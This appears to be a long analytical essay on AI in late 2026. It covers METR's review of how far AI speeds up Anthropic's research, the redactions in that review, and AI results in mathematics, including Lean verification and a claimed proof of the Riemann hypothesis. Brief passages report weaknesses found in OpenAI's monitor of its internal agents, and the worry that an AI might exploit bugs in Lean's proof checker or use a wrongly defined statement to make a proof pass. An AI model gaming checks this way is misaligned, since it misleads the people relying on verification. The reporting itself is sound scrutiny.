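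Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast much further in November, based on one estimate. When a model assigns an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. The forecasters looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. METR had said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A speed-up at the low end would justify much less of the revision.

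## An outside verdict on AI's speed-up of research at Anthropic

The estimate that moved Lifland and colleagues came from METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Anthropic had a stake in the number because its safety policy set a capability threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a company has promised stronger safeguards or further review. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached the doubling. METR examined the private evidence and concluded in November that Anthropic plausibly had, but METR could not publish most of the evidence that persuaded it.

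### The threshold and the August report

The threshold is an early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI faster than people can make it safe. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives its two conditions as they have stood since July. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Both conditions leave room for argument. For example, someone has to decide when AI began to contribute "much".

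Anthropic published its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for how much the company had voluntarily revealed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and that research was significantly faster but had not doubled in speed. The trade site SiliconANGLE quoted Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was also using a model it called Model 2, which appeared to be stronger than anything it sold and which it did not plan to release. Outsiders therefore could not test one of the models most relevant to how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

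METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its wording with that of the public version. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

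The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, and Anthropic admitted some doubt. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could mean 1.3 or 1.97, and readers need to know which to judge how close the company is to its threshold. According to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

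METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject before. In May METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of the company's February report, which judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be very low. METR agreed with that conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before AI could do all of the research itself.

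### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As usual, METR took no payment. It had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

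Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

Midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

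METR has also examined OpenAI from the inside. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found weaknesses in the version that existed up to 21 July. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this.

### How much faster

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025:

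acceleration = points gained per month after October 2025 ÷ points gained per month before

At 1.9 times the old rate, the company makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 23 months (12 × 1.9).

| Estimate | Acceleration | Months of earlier progress made in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | 23 (18–34) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1–2.9 | 13–35 |
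| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | 24 (16–36) |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Changing that assumption produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa, METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The evidence that the pace has changed at all is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has doubled.

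Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that the company made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue this. METR placed the unreleased models on the timeline by the date when most employees could use them.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case adding those developers' models would distort the comparison and 1.9 could still be right. The first possibility is a problem for METR's conclusion, because a slow stretch before late 2025 would have the same effect. The threshold is based on the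 *fastest* sustained rate of progress before AI helped much, so using a slow baseline would make the threshold seem closer than it is.

All these figures are about well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

### How much of it was AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

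If 80% means four fifths of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old rate

which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used. On a strict reading AI had not doubled the pace by itself. But the policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI, and a share of 80% would seem to satisfy that.

Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that AI must be speeding up individual researchers by far more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from more training compute, at a rate c, and partly from better algorithms, at a rate s. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve at

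2(c + s) − c = 2s + c

or 2 + c/s times their old rate. That is 2.5 to 3 times if compute used to contribute between half as much as algorithms and the same amount. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, she takes a range of 2 to 3 and squares it, which means labour must have grown four- to ninefold. She then raises this to about ten, because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

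In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra thinks this lines up surprisingly well with her estimate, but the polls are weak confirmation. Staff voted with emoji, METR treated the answers as very loose evidence, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Her estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power for experiments, the range of four to nine would shrink to about three to five.

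### A crossed threshold and a low risk

On 5 November, METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The two judgements are consistent because the threshold measures the pace of research, while the risk depends on what the models could do at the time. The models were mostly helping people and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The threshold is meant as an early warning, so it is useful only if it is crossed before the danger is high. METR's concern was that a speed-up from AI could compound,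 because each model helps to build the next.

Anthropic also changed its position. In early November, it told prospective investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

These positions are closer than they sound, because nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to tell whether it is above two. If we treat METR's interval for AECI as a rough probability distribution around 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two, which makes a crossing plausible but not likely. A company that waits for clear proof will probably announce the crossing well after it happens, while one that acts on plausibility will sometimes act too soon. Acting too soon seems the less harmful mistake for an early warning, so METR's wording suits the purpose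 of the threshold better than "not yet".

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both documents. In return, METR could say whether the company had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was removed. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the assessment lists what METR could and could not discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

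Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa writes. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's reason for redacting is serious, because if the evidence shows how a company doubled its pace, publishing it might help competitors do the same, which would worsen the problem the threshold is meant to detect. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and readers can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

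Anthropic removed nothing from an earlier review, although it could have vetoed it altogether. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on the internal report, so it probably contained less that a competitor would want. METR's greater access in the later review gave it better evidence, but also gave Anthropic more reason to withhold that evidence.

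Anthropic announced more access for outside evaluators in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and report reasoned conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company can't veto what they publish of their risk analyses. Giving up a veto is a real concession, but the November redactions show that a company can still withhold a lot without one.

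### Taking METR's word for it

METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Some of its conclusions need more trust than others.

The claim that progress at Anthropic has sped up needs little support. METR could publish the benchmark analysis, including the choices that weaken it, and Anthropic agrees with the finding. The company's agreement is not very strong evidence, however, because it has conflicting interests. It had a reason to stay below its own threshold, but it was also preparing what could be the largest stock-market listing ever, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called on the industry in September to slow down, and the finding supports his argument.

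METR's independence deserves some credit because METR publicly said that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration. It also complained about the redactions, while noting that such complaints could lose it access to companies in future. METR's staff, many of whom worry about catastrophic risk, might be inclined to see acceleration. But Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected a substantial one, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team's surprise makes the finding less likely to come from its wishes or fears.

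Nobody outside the two organisations can check METR's reasoning about the 80%, because Anthropic required METR to withhold its reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. When Anthropic published an argument based on a survey in February, by contrast, METR could find a miscounted answer. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so two careful people with the same files might reach different numbers. Within METR's own team, not everyone agreed even on the doubling.

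*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Chan and Huamani stated the finding more strongly, saying that no bottlenecks were holding progress back. Any extrapolation from a doubled pace to superintelligence depends heavily on this finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Readers have good reason to take the possibility of further acceleration seriously, but they can't tell whether METR looked for bottlenecks in the right places.

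In September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argued that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Six weeks later, Cotra called METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, but pointed out that the reasons for its claim about AI's share were redacted. She was probably right both times. The assessment is better evidence than the public had before, but it doesn't give other people what they would need to correct it. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get an assessment at all, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

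## Who checks that an AI result in mathematics is correct

Anthropic withheld most of the evidence for its speed-up, but a company can publish a mathematical proof in full, and anyone able to follow it can check it. Few people can follow the hardest proofs, so most readers still need a certifier. In July 2025, exam markers certified AI's most publicised mathematics. By November 2026, the certifiers were programs that check proofs written in the programming language Lean, and the people who run those programs.

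### Two gold-medal scores

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school pupils six hard problems, each worth seven points. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested an unreleased model on that year's problems. Both models solved the first five and failed on the sixth, so both companies announced a score of 35 out of 42, exactly the cutoff for a gold medal.

Marking an olympiad script takes judgement. vEnhance (2025) explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the organisers write a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, setting out what partial progress is worth. Coordinators from the host country then agree each mark with the leader of the student's team. Joseph Myers, who contributes to Lean's mathematics library, pointed out a few weeks before the contest that nobody could properly compare an AI's score with the students' without these schemes, which the IMO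 doesn't publish (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). He thought developers who wanted an independent assessment should already have been talking to the organisers.

Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI found its own markers, according to an announcement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

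| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Saturday 19 July | Monday 21 July |
| Markers | Three former IMO medallists, who had to agree | IMO coordinators |
| Criteria | The markers' own | The same as for students |
| Help for the model | No tools or internet access | A collection of good solutions to other problems, and general hints |

Losing one point would have turned either Google's or OpenAI's gold into silver. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, argued on X that OpenAI therefore could not claim a medal without the official marking scheme. He was right that nobody could be sure of the exact score. But OpenAI had published its proofs, so others could check them for gaps. In the discussion of *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a reader who had looked at some of both companies' solutions thought they were complete, although OpenAI's were in peculiar English.

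Most of the anger was about timing. The Express Tribune reported that the IMO had asked the companies it worked with to wait until 28 July, but OpenAI announced its score on the day of the closing ceremony. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a post on LessWrong, relayed a coordinator's remark that the jury and coordinators generally found this "rude and inappropriate". Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked the company only to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so. Willison also reported a conflicting account from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said his company had respected the IMO's original request. Google also published a week before 28 July, but Hassabis said it had permission.

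According to posts by Brown quoted in the Zulip Chat Archive's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), the IMO had invited OpenAI to enter a Lean version of the contest about two months earlier. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody had offered it a version of the contest in ordinary language. If OpenAI had accepted, a program would have marked the proofs and the choice of medallists would not have mattered.

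Google could now call its result official because the IMO had confirmed that the submitted answers were complete and correct. But the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* that the organization "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing the companies used and whether people had helped. A model might write many solutions to a problem and submit the best, which no student can do. Google notes at the bottom of its announcement that the IMO's review did not cover its system or processes.

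Outsiders could test only the models that companies had released. *MathArena* (2025) tested several on the same six problems, and the best scored slightly under 40%, or about 17 points, which would not have earned a bronze medal. The gap between 17 and 35 points could have come from better models, more computing time or both, and nobody could tell which from the marked scripts. Correctness was easier to settle than significance, which even a fully certified score left open. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argued that the five solved problems required no abilities beyond those existing models had already shown.

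### Ten problems that people had already solved

In October 2025, OpenAI wrongly credited GPT-5 with ten correct solutions to mathematical problems. The problems came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

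GPT-5 had searched the literature and found existing solutions to the problems. Bloom corrected Weil within about a day, calling the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, which was fair, though he also ran OpenAI's main rival. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had helped publicise the results, accepted that the model had found only existing solutions but argued that this was valuable because searching the mathematical literature is hard.

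Bubeck had a point that existing solutions can be hard to find. A solution can go unnoticed for decades in a paper that uses different terms from the problem, and the person who knew the list of problems best had missed ten solutions. But the claim that an AI is a useful search tool is much smaller than the claim that it can solve problems Erdős could not.

All ten solutions could have been translated into Lean and passed, and Weil's claim would still have been wrong. Only someone who knew what "open" meant on one website could see the problem. The correction came quickly because the list was public and its keeper was on X. It would have been much slower if the answers had been hidden in private training data. The episode soon became outdated as evidence of what AI can do, because an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in geometry in May 2026.

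### A counterexample that anyone can check

Some results need no special certifier. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps that move points around using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such map is

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches the area around each point, is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 everywhere. Another map of the same kind, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), undoes the original. Keller conjectured that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some map of this kind undoes the original.

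On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that an AI model had found. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place. The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three.

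A standard algebra program or a patient undergraduate could check this by working out the determinant, seeing that every term except −2 cancels, and substituting the three points. Somebody had also checked it in Lean by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up the next morning.

Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check that the counterexample is correct but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Human checking works worst on long proofs. Buzzard thought in July that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible padding.

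### How a Lean check works

Thomas Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. After about four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a project to have computers check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the project took about 20 work-years and produced some 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement that month also came with a Lean version.

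Someone using Lean writes a formal statement and then a proof of it. Lean expands the proof into elementary logical steps, and its kernel, a small program, checks each one. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the rest of the software can therefore contain mistakes without making the system unsound. The kernel applies the same check to a proof an AI guessed as to one a mathematician carefully worked out. If a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, the check fails, however plausible the step looks.

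Proofs don't have to start from nothing. Mathlib, Lean's main library, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, Hales reports, and authors can use any of them. Underneath are three standard axioms, which Lean's users accept without proof:

- two statements that imply each other are equal
- one can choose an element from any collection that isn't empty
- when a definition treats different objects as equivalent, they become equal in the collection it creates

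An author can add axioms, including false ones, to Lean's standard three, or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Somebody who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line. Lean has a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, and the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises people to check that it prints none beyond the standard three.

The kernel is also software and can have bugs. After AI agents turned out to be good at finding them, Lean's developers published two accounts of kernel problems in August 2026. In response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026). A false proof would have to get past all of them. One, con-leche, has a formal proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming that the set theory behind the proof is consistent.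 A bug in the compiler that turned con-leche into a working program could still make it fail, so its developers made a second version in another language.

Some Lean users worried that an AI told to prove something difficult might look for a bug in Lean's kernel instead. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* still recommends treating unreviewed AI proofs like deliberate attempts to mislead.

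### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

No kernel can tell whether a formal statement means what its author says it means. Consider perfect numbers. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its proper divisors, the ones smaller than itself, as 6 does:

6 = 1 + 2 + 3

Whether any odd number is perfect is one of the oldest questions in mathematics. Suppose an AI writes the definition in Lean but leaves out "proper", so that a number counts as perfect if it equals the sum of *all* its divisors. The AI can then prove that an odd perfect number exists:

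1. Take the number 1. Its only divisor is 1.
2. The sum of its divisors is 1, so it is perfect.
3. It is also odd, so an odd perfect number exists.

Every step follows from the definition. Lean and any independent kernel would accept the proof, and the list of axioms would look normal. The theorem is true, but it isn't about perfect numbers. Under the right definition, the second step fails because 1 has no proper divisors, so their sum is 0. A person could catch the mistake by trying the definition on 6, which is perfect, but whose divisors, including 6 itself, add up to 12.

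In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous Sonny built several tiny files of this sort, including one in which 1 is a prime number. Three of them passed every automated check, including one by a separately written kernel, and only reading the definitions exposed them.

A mistake that makes a formal statement false will usually stop the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and can't be proved. The dangerous mistakes are those that make the proof easier, and an AI that tries thousands of approaches may well stumble on one without any intent to deceive.

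Sometimes the formal statement is accurate but covers less than a hurried reader assumes. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% came with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader could easily take "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean has checked the main theorem.

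Some theorems have statements that are too long to read comfortably. In autumn 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's software proved the theorem with them. This reasoning is close to the experimenters' regress, in which physicists judged a detector by whether it gave the expected answer. This problem is easier to escape, though, because the definitions are public and people can read them.

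### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis had a much shorter statement. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, about a function ζ(s) whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathlib's version says, in effect, that

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

The exclusion of 1 shows how much care even one line needs. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an artificial one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, described the formal statement and the theory behind it well before anyone had a proof to promote.

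On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalisation to a family of related functions. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that wrong proofs of the hypothesis appear every year, and that this one came with a four-page note and no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second, without sleep, would take over six months.

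The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof.
- Two tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. For this, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and relied only on Mathlib.
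- Several kernels had accepted the proof. They ran on an exported copy, which any malicious code in the original files could not affect.

Mathematicians also published their own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) scanned the files for hidden assumptions, confirmed that the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and had a second kernel check the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, lemmas and so on) they depend on. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) posted logs and a 7.7-gigabyte copy of the proof so that others could repeat the tests. On his machine, con-leche took three and a quarter minutes.

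Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Another checker ran out of steps on five files until Sutherland raised its limit. Someone had to judge that these failures came from limitations of the software and were not signs of a false proof. That kind of judgement kept Weber's critics arguing about gravitational waves for years. Here, a newer version or a higher limit fixed each failure within hours, and the logs are public.

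The checks were less independent of Anthropic than they look. Claude wrote con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and both Rubinstein and Sutherland used Anthropic's programming agent to run their tests. This would be troubling if these were the only checks, but Lean's official kernel and other separately written kernels also accepted the proof, and dozens of people had compiled it, so an error would have had to get past all of them.

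On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Its theorem statements were identical to the original's, so nobody had to check their meaning again. According to Rubinstein, it passed the checks of all six kernels he tried.

None of this means that people understand the proof. Rubinstein also began a guide in ordinary mathematical language, using three companies' AI tools. Two days after the announcement, it was 265 pages long and still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen others that it left unproved. Lean had already checked the steps that were not yet explained in the guide. Before 2026, specialists usually had to understand a proof to certify it, so a famous theorem rarely became certain so far ahead of anyone's understanding of it.

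### Who found the proof

In the 1980s the makers of the VIPER microchip and their critics could disagree about what counted as a proof. Mathematicians who accept Lean's rules and Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis have little to dispute about whether it is true. The Lean files don't show who deserves credit for the proof, how much it matters to mathematics, or how much it matters as evidence of what AI can do.

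Most of what is known about how Alpöge and Claude divided the work comes from Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with dozens of astonishing steps and describes one in detail, a suggestion about how many times to repeat a construction.

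Alpöge is the person best placed to give this account, and he gives away credit that he could have kept, which makes it more believable. But he also works for the company that sells Claude. He calls the argument a descendant of one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and his timeline begins on 6 October with a related announcement by OpenAI, whose AI may therefore deserve some of the credit. To judge how much each contributed, other mathematicians would need to see Alpöge's conversations with Claude.

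## Who says what an AI result in mathematics is worth

A proof can be verified in Lean and still prove something nobody cares about. Mathematicians have usually decided among themselves, over years, what a theorem is worth by choosing what to teach, extend and reward. In 2026 AI companies began announcing solutions to famous problems as evidence of what their models could do. Many mathematicians objected to how the companies released the proofs, and some thought the companies valued the proofs for the wrong reason.

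### The Leiden Declaration

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics came out around the start of June 2026, shortly after an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's geometry conjecture. The timing was partly coincidental, because work on the declaration had begun the previous autumn, when about 60 researchers and policymakers met at Leiden University. According to Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, its main demands are that researchers disclose their use of AI, that every paper go through peer review, and that academics get public funding and legal help so that they aren't at a disadvantage against companies.

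The paper's main concerns were reliability and openness. It argued that anyone with the right expertise can check a human proof, whereas AI makes errors that are hard to spot. Journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven, complained that companies keep key details private. Google DeepMind had taken more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, which solved three competition problems in 2024.

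Peer review is a sensible way to assess AI proofs when there are few of them, but in October OpenAI released 722 papers on one day. If each paper took a specialist a month to referee, reviewing them all would take 60 years of specialists' time. Lean, a proof-checking software system, can do much of the checking for referees. By September, the debate had shifted to whether a correct proof that nobody understands is worth much.

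### Navier–Stokes and the Fields medallists

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Viscosity smooths a flow out, while the fluid's own momentum can concentrate it, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. An answer from an internal OpenAI model became public on 8 September. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), solutions to the equations can develop a singularity, or "blow up", in finite time.

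OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result on a call with reporters. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, pointed out the contrast with the mathematicians disputing OpenAI's account, who had published Lean versions of their own work. OpenAI's written announcement, dated the same day, links to a paper and a Lean proof. The complaint about secrecy therefore soon lost most of its force, though the complaint about credit did not.

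Those mathematicians were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who later announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises both sides. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's programming agent Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and then set its agents to work on all the open ones. The agents solved Navier–Stokes on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started.

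Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions, which contained all the pair's drafts. OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. OpenAI offered to wait for him to publish, or to let him write a paper about its result, but it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

Nobody has shown that the model learned from the drafts. But the rumour alone helped OpenAI, because it suggested that the problem was within reach and worth the expense. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* puts the computing bill in the millions of dollars. Even Quanta Magazine, a careful publication, was inconsistent about whom to credit. The headline of its *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits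 AI, but the summary beneath it credits "mathematicians at OpenAI".

Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration. Tao posted the text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) and regretted that the signatories had lacked the time to consult as widely as the Leiden group had.

The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that a solution is no longer a reliable sign of better understanding, which is what mathematicians want. Until recently, nobody could solve a famous problem without new ideas, and other people then spent years explaining and simplifying the proof until students could learn it from a textbook. A company that treats the problem as a benchmark can get the solution and skip the rest. The medallists also complained that rushed announcements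 leave out the earlier work on which a proof depends.

Tao's signature mattered because he had been one of the profession's best-known optimists about AI. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before. Tao wrote with mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement" in the week of the announcement, and said companies were racing to build powerful, autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society".

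### Mathematicians who disagreed with the declaration

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but did not sign the medallists' letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to the medallists ranking understanding above problem-solving. He argues that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament was wrong.

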